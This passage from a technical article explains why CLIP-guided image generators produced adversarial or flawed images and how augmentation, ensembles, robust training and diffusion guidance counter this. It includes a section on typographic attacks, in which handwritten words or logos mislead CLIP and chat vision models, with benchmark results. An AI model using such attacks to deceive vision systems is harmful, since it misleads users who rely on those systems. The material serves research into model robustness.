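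Freiberger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the modality gap: CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the sphere. Even matching pairs therefore score only about 0.3, and natural images rarely score higher. An optimizer that isn't confined to natural images can exceed that score and bring an image closer to many texts at once. To test this, the researchers moved the two groups of embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their averages. The image that had outscored 99.9 percent of photographs now outscored only 3.2 percent, but a new image optimized against the shifted model still outscored 63.2 percent. This suggests that the gap accounts for part of the weakness, but that partly closing it doesn't make the score safe to optimize.

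These results also show the limits of the linear approximation. Fooling CLIP about ten texts at once takes a much larger change to the image than fooling it about one, and larger than a linear model would predict. If the ten texts had unrelated weights of 0.001, a linear model would predict that a single change of 1/255 per value could raise all ten scores by roughly 0.15 each. At 10/255 the predicted rise is 1.5, although a cosine cannot exceed 1. In practice, Freiberger and colleagues got poor results with changes of up to 10/255 and had to go to 15/255, which left visible artefacts.

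The same attack worked on BLIP and SigLIP, two later image-text models, and somewhat less well on a version of CLIP with a different type of image encoder. In all these cases, as with the FGSM photograph and the dog, the model's high score is wrong because the image doesn't fit any reasonable reading of the text.

### Words in the picture

Some of the other failures visible in the notebooks' output are less clearly mistakes by CLIP. The best known is that VQGAN+CLIP often spelled out its prompt inside the image, so the prompt "peas" could produce green spheres and the letters of the word.

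Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, traced this to individual units of CLIP's image encoder. According to OpenAI's summary, one unit responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank by writing dollar signs over it. They called this a typographic attack. It requires only pen and paper. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod.

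Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, measured how often generated images contained text from the prompt. They made 1,000 VQGAN+CLIP images from English words and 1,000 from nonsense strings such as "vfnpcd", and ran text-recognition software on the results. They then repeated this with CLIP embeddings from which a learned projection had removed most of the information about spelling. The share of images with legible pieces of the prompt was about 29 percentage points higher with ordinary CLIP. Nonsense strings led to writing more often than real words did, as one would expect, since they don't name anything to draw. The projection also raised CLIP's accuracy on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, from 49.4 to 77.2 percent.

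Whether CLIP is wrong here depends on the case. It was trained to find the caption that belonged to an image, and on the internet a picture containing the word "peas" very often has "peas" in its caption. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted the correct class name onto all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 percent. He doesn't consider a misleading sticker an adversarial attack in the traditional sense. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, people on Twitter also found that CLIP classified some of the attacked photographs correctly, though not all, once the candidate captions mentioned the writing. The labelled apple's score therefore partly reflects which words would accompany the picture, which isn't what the user was asking. CLIP's choice of "piggy bank" for the dog is harder to defend, because hardly anyone would write that caption under a picture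 of a dog.

Typographic attacks outlived the notebooks. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects next to handwritten notes, 1,162 pictures in all, and had models choose between the object and the word on the note. Across 99 CLIP-like models, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average compared with the same photographs with the writing covered. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1 to 40.1 percent, which is below chance for a choice between two answers. SigLIP fell only to 81.4. Among chat models that accept images, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.3 to 91.1 percent and GPT-4o from 99.5 to 96.8, while the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 dropped from 99.1 to 52.0. (The chat models answered a written multiple-choice question, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with those of the CLIP-like models.)

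In that test, the same architecture scored anywhere from 68 to 92 percent depending on its training data. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), however, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues found that careful selection of the training data hardly reduced the success of a related attack, in which they pasted logos and scraps of text from web graphics into an image. Both results may hold because the attacks differ.

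### Too many sailboats, and texture without layout

*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) describes several more visible failures. Instead of using a generator, the program adjusts the positions, widths and colours of a set of curves by gradient descent. Given the prompt "a realistic painting of a sailboat", it drew many sailboats. The high score isn't unreasonable, since the picture does contain a sailboat, but people who ask for "a sailboat" expect only one. Averaging the score over random crops may have encouraged the extra boats, because a boat can improve the score of a crop that would otherwise show only water. CLIP did have some information about the number of boats, since the program drew a single boat in the centre when Frans and colleagues added a penalty for similarity to "many sailboats".

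The prompt "Fast Food" produced an image of hamburgers, a McDonald's logo and two joggers in a race. Its high score is defensible because "fast" can refer to a type of food or to speed. The training captions presumably contained both meanings, and nothing in the objective makes the program choose one, whereas a person would choose before starting to draw.

An image can also score high with the right textures but no coherent layout. When Frans and colleagues optimized raw pixels instead of curves, with the same random crops, they got interesting textures but no coherent shapes or composition. This is probably because CLIP was trained to pick a photograph's caption out of 32,768. Detecting fur, whiskers and grass usually helps with that task, but checking that the whiskers are on the face rarely does, because in photographs they nearly always are. If so, the score measures whether the right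 features are present, not whether they are arranged correctly. That was enough to match captions to real photographs, but a user who wants a picture also needs the right arrangement, which in 2021 had to come mostly from the generator.

### What each generator rules out

Optimizing raw pixels can in principle produce any image, but in practice it has trouble producing large, clean shapes. In *Attempting to generate images using nothing but CLIP*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, one user reported that gradient descent on pixels "sort of works" but came nowhere near Stable Diffusion. Someone replied that a more meaningful latent space, such as that of BigGAN or VQGAN, might work better, and that this was how the AI art scene had begun.

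The coordinate network in Deep Daze makes stray specks less likely, but it doesn't make a plausible face more likely than an implausible one. The curves in CLIPDraw constrain the image more, because they can't easily form fine pixel patterns. The drawings are recognizable but lack photographic texture. With only 16 strokes, for example, the Eiffel Tower is a few straight lines. Even so, when Frans and colleagues switched off the random crops and perspective shifts, CLIPDraw produced drawings that scored high but looked like nonsense.

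BigGAN limits the search to a much smaller range of images than raw pixels allow. StyleGAN models, which some researchers also combined with CLIP in 2021, have an even smaller range, since each usually covers one kind of subject, such as faces or cars. BigGAN was trained on whole images, so it supplies layout as well as texture, usually with one object near the centre. It does poorly at combining things that don't appear together in ImageNet. In Liu and colleagues' tests, "a dog near a boat" produced a boat with a sail like a dog, and "A butterfly near a boat" produced only the butterfly. They solved this by generating two images, pasting one into the other, and optimizing both together.

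BigGAN also keeps to natural-looking images only for latent codes like those used in training. When Liu and colleagues started from random class vectors instead of the 1,000 that BigGAN had learned, the first images were noise, and they were still noise after optimization. Even an image that looks entirely natural can have the wrong score, as the dog that scored as a cat shows, so a generator can prevent meaningless images more easily than mismatched ones.

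VQGAN has little of BigGAN's control over layout, but it can produce a wider range of images. Its heavy compression removes most of the fine pixel patterns that an attack on raw pixels would use. Each small region of the image looks like a piece of a photograph, but nearly any arrangement of pieces is possible because the notebooks left out the transformer that had learned composition. VQGAN+CLIP could therefore draw far more subjects than Big Sleep, but its typical defect was plausible texture without a coherent layout. It was least reliable at drawing long-range structure, such as a body with the right number of legs.

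Freiberger and colleagues searched through latent codes for the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, which is similar in purpose to VQGAN's. Their images scored 0.32 to 0.38 on the ten titles, compared with about 0.54 for raw pixels. The gap gives a rough idea of how much a decoder of this sort protects against fooling CLIP, though some of it must also come from the search method, which used no gradients. The decoder made fooling CLIP harder but didn't prevent it, since the images still matched or beat the real paintings' scores.

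A diffusion model uses what it learned about natural images at every sampling step, so it can partly undo a bad change caused by CLIP guidance before the next one. This only works if the model has learned the subject. Replicate's description of an early CLIP-guided diffusion program, whose model was trained on ImageNet, warns that results are heavily biased towards that dataset and recommends concrete, photographic captions over abstract ones. The CLIP score was still unreliable even with repeated correction. Nichol and colleagues found with GLIDE that the images with higher CLIP scores weren't the ones people preferred.

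## Random crops and other augmentations against adversarial images

A generator limits which images the optimizer can reach, but some of those images still score far higher than they should. The notebooks therefore also averaged the score over many randomly altered copies of the image. Most of these copies began as cutouts, which are random square crops scaled to CLIP's input size and scored separately.

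### From one image to 32 cutouts

Crowson and colleagues list their augmentations but give no rule for how large a crop should be or where it should lie. The notebooks' code has one. For an image whose shorter side is $S$ pixels and a CLIP model with an input size of 224, the side of a cutout is

$$\ell=224+u^{p}\,(S-224)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With the setting $p=1$ every size is equally likely, and a higher $p$ favours small crops. (Disco Diffusion later let users change the mix of crops during a run.) For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the procedure goes as follows.

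1. **Choose a size and a position.** The side comes out between 224 and 512 pixels. All positions at which the square fits inside the image are equally likely.
2. **Crop and resize.** The program cuts out the square and scales it to 224 by 224. The smallest crops keep every pixel, so they show texture in full detail. The largest show the composition but lose more than half the resolution in each direction.
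3. **Flip.** About half the copies become mirror images.
4. **Warp.** An affine change rotates, shifts, scales or slants the copy. A perspective change tilts it, as if the viewer stood at an angle to it.
5. **Jitter the colour.** Brightness, contrast, saturation and hue shift a little.
6. **Add noise.** Every value receives a small random amount.
7. **Score each copy.**
8. **Average the results.**

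The widely used program derived from Crowson's notebooks makes 32 cutouts per iteration by default, so a run of 400 iterations scores 12,800 cutouts to produce one image.

Each crop's gradient reaches only the pixels in that crop, so some pixels get more guidance than others. By the rule above, a pixel in the centre lies in nearly every crop. A pixel at the very corner lies only in crops that touch both edges there, which are about 0.2 percent of the total, or roughly 29 of the 12,800.

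### AugCLIP and where the idea came from

Liu and colleagues wrote the averaged score down as an objective of its own, which they call AugCLIP:

$$s_{\text{Aug}}(x,c)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s(x',c)\big]$$

Here $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the distribution of altered copies of the image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all of them. The random changes come from DiffAugment, a published set that covers colour, shifts, resizing and "cutout". In DiffAugment, "cutout" means blanking out a random square of the image, whereas in the CLIP notebooks a cutout is the square that is kept.

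The idea is older than CLIP. DeepDream shifted the picture by a random number of pixels before each step. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the general technique, which they called transformation robustness. Plain gradient ascent had given them patterns of fine noise. Randomly shifting, rotating and scaling the image before each step favoured patterns that kept the activation high despite these changes, and these were much easier to recognize. DeepDream made one random shift per step rather than 32, so the technique can work without averaging many copies, which helps explain why it works.

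### Two explanations

Crowson and colleagues say augmentation helps because the gradient from a single image is noisy. Most of what matters in a picture survives a crop or a change of colour, so averaging the gradient over many altered copies makes each update steadier. Liu and colleagues say augmentation helps because an adversarial pattern has to raise the score of most altered copies at once, which is much harder than raising the score of one image.

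Both are right, but they concern different things. Let $T_1,\dots,T_n$ be the random changes drawn in one iteration. The program follows

$$g_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x\, s(T_i(x),c)$$

The expected value of $g_n$ is the gradient of $s_{\text{Aug}}$ for any $n$, even $n=1$, so the number of copies doesn't change which objective the search maximizes. It only changes how much a single estimate varies around the true gradient. This noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so 32 independent views reduce it by a factor of about 5.7 compared with one view, and halving it again takes 128 views. The kinds and strength of the random changes, by contrast, define $s_{\text{Aug}}$ and so determine which images score well.

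"Noisy" is also ambiguous here. A program that scores only the unaltered image has no sampling noise, because the same image always gives the same gradient. That gradient may look like noise because its values vary sharply from pixel to pixel, but averaging identical samples can't smooth it. Only random changes to the image can, and they do it by changing the objective. Crowson and colleagues' explanation is therefore a good reason to use 32 random crops instead of one, but it doesn't explain why random crops are needed at all.

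For the linear judge with 150,528 weights averaging 0.001 in size, changing every colour value by 1/255 to match the signs of the weights raised the score by 0.59. If the program averages the score over 64 shifts of the image, from 0 to 7 pixels horizontally and vertically, each colour value is in effect multiplied by the average of 64 different weights. When neighbouring weights are unrelated, that average is only about an eighth as large as a single weight, and the best possible change of 1/255 raises the averaged score by about 0.07. But when the weights are similar across a whole area, as they would be if red anywhere in that area raised the score, averaging hardly changes them. Averaging over shifts therefore suppresses the judge's sensitivity to exact pixel positions and keeps its sensitivity to larger shapes.

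Adding noise to the image helps only where the score is nonlinear, because in a weighted sum the noise averages to zero. Suppose that along some direction the score is $0.1x+0.02\sin(50x)$, a slow rise with a fine ripple on top. The ripple's slope reaches 1, ten times that of the rise, so gradient ascent stops at the nearest crest. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies the ripple by $e^{-12.5}$, about four millionths, and leaves the rise unchanged.

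Ganz and Elad saw something like this in CLIP itself. Ordinary CLIP's gradients looked meaningless and blocky, the latter because the model they used cuts its input into large square patches. When they averaged the gradients over random noise, the blocks faded and the gradients matched the text somewhat better.

Random crops and other augmentations don't make adversarial images impossible. Athalye and colleagues used nearly the same formula for an attack in 2017. They maximized a classifier's expected score for "rifle" over many viewpoints and 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labeled a rifle from almost every angle.

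The number of copies matters too, because a run is short. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, noise included. If one latent value has a true gradient $\mu$ and a single random view adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the value moves in the right direction by roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2/n}}$$

per iteration. For $\mu=0.18\,\sigma$, this is 18 percent of the learning rate with one view and 71 percent with 32. Four times the progress per iteration is a lot when there are only 400 of them.

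One could separate the two effects by drawing 32 crops at the start and reusing them for the whole run. The gradient would then have no sampling noise, but the optimizer could settle on a pattern that suits only those 32 crops. If fresh crops gave better pictures than fixed ones, the difference would have to come from the objective.

### How well it worked

The clearest example is the dog-to-cat search, where the ordinary CLIP score rose about as much for the recoloured dog as for the white cat. The AugCLIP score did not rise similarly for the recoloured dog, so it could be used to distinguish the failed search from the successful one. AugCLIP also withstood the one-step attack that had worked on a photograph, but this is a weak test because the optimizer in a notebook takes hundreds of steps.

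A search guided by AugCLIP could still stop at a poor image, so Liu and colleagues first drew 10,000 random latent codes for BigGAN, kept at most 15 with the highest AugCLIP scores, and optimized a weighted mixture of them. Some of the quality of FuseDream's images must come from this choice of starting points.

The best numbers come from Ganz and Elad's tests with CLIPDraw, which draws with curves. Frans and colleagues had already found that it drew high-scoring nonsense without augmentations. Ganz and Elad made drawings for 100 prompts, with and without augmentations, using both ordinary CLIP and CLIPAG, their copy of CLIP trained further on adversarial images. They then used two other CLIP models, which had played no part in the drawing, to pick each drawing's prompt out of all 100. Random guessing would be right 1 percent of the time.

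| Judge during drawing | Augmentations | Aesthetic score (1 to 10) | Correct picks, ConvNeXt model | Correct picks, ViT-H/14 model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CLIP | off | 3.70 | 2% | 1% |
| Ordinary CLIP | on | 4.14 | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | off | 3.98 | 19% | 32% |
| CLIPAG | on | 4.31 | 52% | 72% |

Without augmentations, the other models did no better than chance on the drawings made with ordinary CLIP. With augmentations, ViT-H/14 recognized 70 percent of the drawings, up from 1 percent. The test involved no human judges, and the aesthetic score is also an estimate, produced by a CLIP-based model trained on human ratings. Still, such a large rise is hard to explain unless the drawings made with augmentations do show something of their subjects.

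VQGAN+CLIP also needed augmentations. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) reports that the program produced meaningless images without them, so the VQGAN decoder alone was not enough to prevent adversarial images.

To find out what each kind of augmentation contributes, Crowson and colleagues compared images made with no augmentations, with a single kind, and with all of them. They judged that affine changes reduced clutter and unwanted duplicates, perspective changes made the three-dimensional geometry more consistent, and noise separated the foreground better from the background. The perspective effect is plausible, since a building with skewed walls probably looks even worse when tilted. But the evidence is a handful of pictures, and one picture per setting can't show how much of a difference is luck. The researchers had people rate their program against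 other systems, but they report no ratings for this comparison. Although they title the comparison "Number of Augmentations", it varies the kinds of augmentation and doesn't show whether 32 copies work better than eight.

### Repeated objects and weak layout

CLIP receives each cutout as a complete picture, with no information about its position in the image. Extra objects, such as CLIPDraw's many sailboats, can therefore raise the average similarity score across cutouts.

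The size of this effect depends on the crop rule. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, about 81 percent of the crops contain all of a boat 128 pixels wide and high if it sits exactly in the centre. If the boat is at the same height but with a gap of only 32 pixels between it and the left edge, about 33 percent do. The average score therefore tends to rise if the boat moves towards the middle, or if a second boat appears on the right. Both changes are visible in pictures of the period, though generators trained on centred photographs are also more likely to place subjects in the middle.

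Crowson and colleagues considered whether a crop might miss an important object, and report that this "does not cause any issues" in practice. Yet in their own comparison they also credit affine transformations with reducing unwanted duplicates, so some images must have contained duplicates.

Layout suffers for a related reason. The objective averages the scores of separate crops, and no term compares one crop with another, so two crops can each show half of a convincing animal without the halves fitting together. Only large crops can reveal this, and with $p=1$ fewer than one in five covers at least four fifths of the image. Even with large crops, CLIP is poor at detecting bad arrangements. For the prompt "An elephant on top of a roof", Liu and colleagues pasted a separately generated elephant into the background, which left a clearly visible seam. Adding a second objective that measured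 how well the two parts matched removed the seam, but the AugCLIP score stayed about the same.

Random changes also limit what a prompt can control. If the program flips each copy with a probability of one half, an image and its mirror image have the same average score. The prompt "a lighthouse to the left of a boat" then can't favour an image with the lighthouse on the left, however accurately CLIP might encode the phrase. Lettering has the same problem, because half the copies show it reversed. Small colour jitter is harmless, but a strong change of saturation would work against a prompt for a black-and-white photograph. Liu and colleagues argue that augmentation preserves the meaning of the score because CLIP's training included images with different colours, views and positions. Photographs on the internet do vary in these ways, but the only random change during CLIP's training was a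 square crop, so the model may not handle tilted or noisy copies well.

### Scoring with several CLIP models

Averaging over judges is the natural next step after averaging over views. With $K$ CLIP models and weights $w_k$, the program maximizes

$$s_{\text{ens}}(x,c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,s_k(x,c)$$

where each $s_k$ can itself be an average over cutouts. Crowson and colleagues mention such ensembles as a way to better images for people with much more computing power, and left them out of their paper's method. Every added model needs its own pass over all the cutouts, forwards and backwards, and the whole program was supposed to fit on a K80.

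Ensembles should work well against fine adversarial patterns, which depend on the weights of one particular model. The drawings that CLIPDraw made without augmentations are evidence of this. They scored highly on the CLIP model that guided them, but two other CLIP models could not match them to their prompts. Optimizing for all three models at once would have required finding drawings that raised all three scores.

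The benefit is smaller for errors that the models share. All CLIP models learned to match captions to images from the internet, so the written word "peas" is likely to score well on every one of them, as are a dozen sailboats. Westerhoff and colleagues found the weakness for written words across 99 CLIP-like models, on average. A standard formula shows how quickly the returns fall off. If each model's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has standard deviation

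$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, four models reduce the error by 21 percent, and infinitely many would reduce it by 29 percent. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula holds for images chosen without regard to the errors, while an optimizer moves towards images on which the errors agree.

Models with different training would share fewer errors. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this using photographs instead of prompts as targets. For each of 100 photographs, they optimized an almost uniformly grey image until its CLIP embedding matched the photograph's. The results looked like noise, but their similarity to the originals was 0.99 when measured with CLIP and 0.07 with DINO, a network trained on images without text. DINO has no text encoder, so a notebook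 can't use it as a second check on how well an image matches a prompt.

### Training the judge itself

Augmentations work around the weaknesses of a finished judge. Adversarial training tries to remove them. For CLIPAG, Ganz and Elad continued CLIP's training with attacked images. In simplified form, they solved

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,c)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le1.5}\big[1-s_\theta(x+\delta,c)\big]$$

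where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the image encoder. For each photograph, the inner step looks for the small change $\delta$ that lowers its score with its own caption the most. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the changed photograph scores well again. Spread evenly over the image, a change of size 1.5 moves each colour value by about 1/255. Ganz and Elad kept the limit this low because they wanted better gradients more than security against attack, and feared that stronger attacks would make CLIP forget too much of its original training. They left the text encoder as it was.

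Measured by ViT-H/14's picks, augmentation alone improved the CLIPDraw results far more (70 percent) than adversarial training alone (32 percent), and combining them added almost nothing (72 percent). Measured by the ConvNeXt model's picks, augmentation alone was again ahead, 31 percent to 19, but adding adversarial training raised the result to 52 percent. Augmentation was therefore the more effective of the two and needed no training, though adversarial training could still add to it.

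Replacing ordinary CLIP with CLIPAG in VQGAN+CLIP improved the match between images and captions only slightly. On 100 COCO captions, a separate CLIP model scored the images at 33.4 with ordinary CLIP and 34.3 with CLIPAG (cosines multiplied by 100). Ganz and Elad then removed the VQGAN and used CLIPAG to optimize pixels directly, starting from a blurry image that already matched the text somewhat. This raised the score to 36.8, though the program still needed random crops. The images matched their captions but didn't look much like photographs. On 30,000 COCO captions, their FID was 42.3, compared with 27.5 for DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE (lower is better).

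CLIP-JEM, Ganz and Elad's energy-based CLIP of 2024, aims to make augmentations unnecessary. Adversarial training as in CLIPAG mainly keeps good images from scoring low, but CLIP guidance fails when bad images score high. Ganz and Elad therefore added such images to the training. For each caption, they started from random pixels and followed the model's gradient to a high-scoring image. They then trained the model to give that image a low score with the caption and the real photograph a high one. The model thus learned from its own adversarial images, much as a GAN's discriminator learns from its generator's output.

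To compare the methods, they trained both on the same architecture and generated images for COCO captions by optimizing pixels:

| Judge | Augmentations | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (×100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPAG | off | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG | on | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM | off | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Augmentations helped CLIPAG a great deal, but CLIP-JEM produced far more realistic images without any. CLIPAG with augmentations still had a higher CLIP score than either CLIP-JEM or CLIPAG without them. An image can match its caption in every random crop without looking like a photograph, and Ganz and Elad blame the augmentations for CLIPAG's less realistic images.

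CLIP-JEM was also harder to fool in a direct attack. On ordinary CLIP, images from a good editing program scored 0.303 with their captions, and random noise scored 0.203. Changing the noise by at most 2/255 per colour value raised its score to 0.304, slightly above that of the edited images. On CLIP-JEM, the same attack raised the noise score only from 0.091 to 0.096, compared with 0.202 for the edited images.

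CLIP-JEM remained weak at layout. On a benchmark for prompts that combine several things, it scored higher than Stable Diffusion 2 at giving objects the right colours (0.57 against 0.51) but lower at placing them in the right relation to each other (0.08 against 0.13). Ganz and Elad attribute the lower score to CLIP's known difficulty with spatial relations. Training against adversarial images can't correct that difficulty.

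Croce and colleagues repeated the comparison by eye, with other robust models. They had trained CLIP image encoders on photographs with attacks of up to 4/255 per value. One of their two methods keeps the embedding of an attacked photograph close to the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le4/255}\big\|f_{\text{orig}}(x)-f(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

Training minimizes this quantity, so the robust encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder. When the researchers optimized pixels for a prompt without augmentations, ordinary CLIP produced mostly noise, while the robust models produced recognizable subjects. With 32 augmented views per step and 1,000 steps of Adam, ordinary CLIP also produced interpretable images, but those from the robust models were still clearly better and had much less fine-grained noise. These pictures were selected and not rated, but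 they match the pattern in the CLIPDraw table.

Their main results used no augmentation because they wanted to see what the model scores as similar, and an average over 32 altered views is a different measure from the one people use in practice. Liu and colleagues' case for augmentation rests on the same point, that random views change the objective.

Robust training unexpectedly brought CLIP closer to human judgments of image similarity. In a test where people had chosen which of two images was more like a third, one ordinary CLIP model agreed with them 87.2 percent of the time and its robust versions 90.6 and 92.3 percent. Under attack, the ordinary model's agreement fell to zero, while the robust versions' fell to 74.3 and 81.9 percent. But the robust models were worse at naming what a photograph shows, so a notebook that uses one may produce less noise and also fail to generate some unusual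 subjects.

### Changing the path instead of the score

Stanislav Fort and Jonathan Whitaker found a way to get recognizable pictures out of CLIP without a generator and without retraining it. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), they build the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to the full 224 by 224, each enlarged to the size of the image:

$$x=\sum_{r}U_r(z_r)$$

Here $z_r$ is the layer with resolution $r$, and $U_r$ enlarges it. Another function keeps the colours within their range. The program optimizes all the layers together.

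In a coarse layer, the gradient for one cell is roughly the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it covers, which is 50,176 pixels in the one-pixel layer. If making the picture slightly redder would raise the score almost everywhere, these contributions add up. In a fine speckled pattern, positive and negative contributions cancel in every layer except the finest. A step of a given size therefore changes broad areas of colour a great deal and pixel-level patterns very little. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a related method in 2017, optimizing an image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels.

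The finest layer alone can produce every possible picture, so the layers don't exclude adversarial images. They don't change the images' scores either. The search mostly avoids adversarial images because it makes large, smooth changes first. This suggests that plain pixel optimization in 2021 produced noise partly because CLIP gave high scores to both noise and recognizable pictures, and pixel-by-pixel steps reached the noise first.

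## CLIP gradients inside diffusion sampling

Diffusion sampling forms broad shapes before detail, as Fort and Whitaker's layered images do. By mid-2021, diffusion models were also better generators than GANs. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) reached an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 6.95 for a deeper version of BigGAN, and their images covered more of the variety of real photographs. Part of the improvement came from steering the sampler with the gradient of an image classifier, which Katherine Crowson's notebooks replaced with CLIP.

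### Classifier guidance

At each sampling step, the diffusion network gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$, and the sampler draws the slightly less noisy image $x_{t-1}$ from the Gaussian they define. To get images of a chosen class $y$, such as Welsh corgis, Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier to estimate $p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$, the probability that the noisy image $x_t$ shows that class. By Bayes' rule, the sampler should then draw from the Gaussian multiplied by the classifier's probability.

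The logarithm of a Gaussian is a parabola. Over the short distance that one step covers, the logarithm of the classifier's probability is close to a straight line, and a parabola plus a straight line is the same parabola with its peak somewhere else. So the variance stays the same and only the mean moves:

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t),\;\Sigma\big)$$

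Here $s$ is the guidance scale. Suppose one colour value has a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.01, and the gradient there is 3. With $s=1$, the mean moves to 0.23, a shift well within the standard deviation of 0.1. With $s=10$, it moves to 0.50, a shift of three standard deviations, and the straight-line approximation is less reliable.

The classifier has to work on $x_t$, which is mostly noise for most of the run. Halfway through the 1,000 steps of Ho and colleagues' schedule, the noise is scaled by 0.96 and the original image by 0.28. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on images this noisy, so its gradient could point in any direction. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained theirs on images with the same kinds of noise used to train the diffusion model, and gave it the step number as a second input.

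Even so, a scale of 1 wasn't enough when the diffusion model was trained without class labels. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50 percent for the intended class, but they didn't look like that class to the researchers. Raising the scale to 10 fixed this and increased the classifier's probability to nearly 100 percent. The table also includes a second diffusion model, trained with class labels. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

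| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without class labels | none | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without class labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels | none | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With class labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

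A scale of $s$ raises the classifier's probability to the power $s$, which concentrates the samples on images to which the classifier assigns the highest probability for the class. These samples look more like the class but cover less of the variety in real photos, so precision rises and recall falls. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the scale tenfold without getting adversarial images.

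### Giving CLIP something clean to look at

Near the end of their paper, Dhariwal and Nichol suggest using a "noisy version of CLIP" to guide a diffusion model with captions. OpenAI later trained one for GLIDE, but in mid-2021 the public had only the ordinary CLIP models, which were trained on clean images. Notebook authors could not afford to retrain CLIP on noisy images.

Crowson's solution has CLIP score the denoised estimate, $\hat x_0=\big(x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and runs the gradient back through the diffusion network to $x_t$. The repository for the Replicate program that packages Crowson's method dates from 21 July 2021, so the first notebook probably appeared between May and July.

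The estimate has no visible noise, but it differs from an ordinary photograph because a network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of all the images that $x_t$ could still turn into. If a boat could equally well end up on the left or the right, the average contains two faint boats. CLIP then scores a picture that no finished image will look like, and this score generally differs from the average score of the possible finished images. A classifier trained on noisy images doesn't have this problem, because it learns to predict class probabilities from $x_t$ directly.

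### One guided step in code

Disco Diffusion, a later notebook built on Crowson's method, has a version that is easy to read line by line, OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider*. Its guidance function starts from the noisy image $x_t$, predicts the noise and computes $\hat x_0$ by the formula above. It then mixes the two images:

$$x_{\text{in}}=w_t\,\hat x_0+(1-w_t)\,x_t,\qquad w_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

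The weight $w_t$ equals the amplitude of the noise in $x_t$. CLIP's input is therefore almost entirely the denoised estimate while $x_t$ is mostly noise, and mostly $x_t$ towards the end, when $x_t$ is nearly clean. If the estimate were perfect, the mixture would still contain noise with an amplitude of $w_t(1-w_t)$. The values below are for Ho and colleagues' schedule, where $t$ counts down from 1,000 to 1.

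| Step $t$ | Image amplitude in $x_t$ | Noise amplitude in $x_t$, and weight of the estimate | Noise left in the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The noise remaining in the mixture peaks at an amplitude of 0.25, around step 165, on a colour scale from −1 to 1. Its amplitude never exceeds half that of the noise in $x_t$ at its noisiest stages. The code contains no explanation for mixing instead of using $\hat x_0$ alone.

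Next, the program cuts 16 views from the mixture, alters them at random and scores each with CLIP. By default it does this four times per step and averages the gradients, so each CLIP model scores 64 views per step. The loss $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is half the squared spherical distance, as in VQGAN+CLIP, and the program multiplies it by the guidance scale $\lambda$.

Two penalties go with it. The smoothness penalty, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. A common form is

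$$L_{\text{TV}}=\operatorname{mean}\big[(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2\big]$$

which costs little for a soft gradient of colour and a lot for speckle. It can't tell speckle from wanted detail, though, so a high weight also smooths away grass and fur. The range penalty discourages colours that a screen cannot show:

$$L_{\text{range}}=\operatorname{mean}\big[(\hat x_0-\operatorname{clamp}(\hat x_0,-1,1))^2\big]$$

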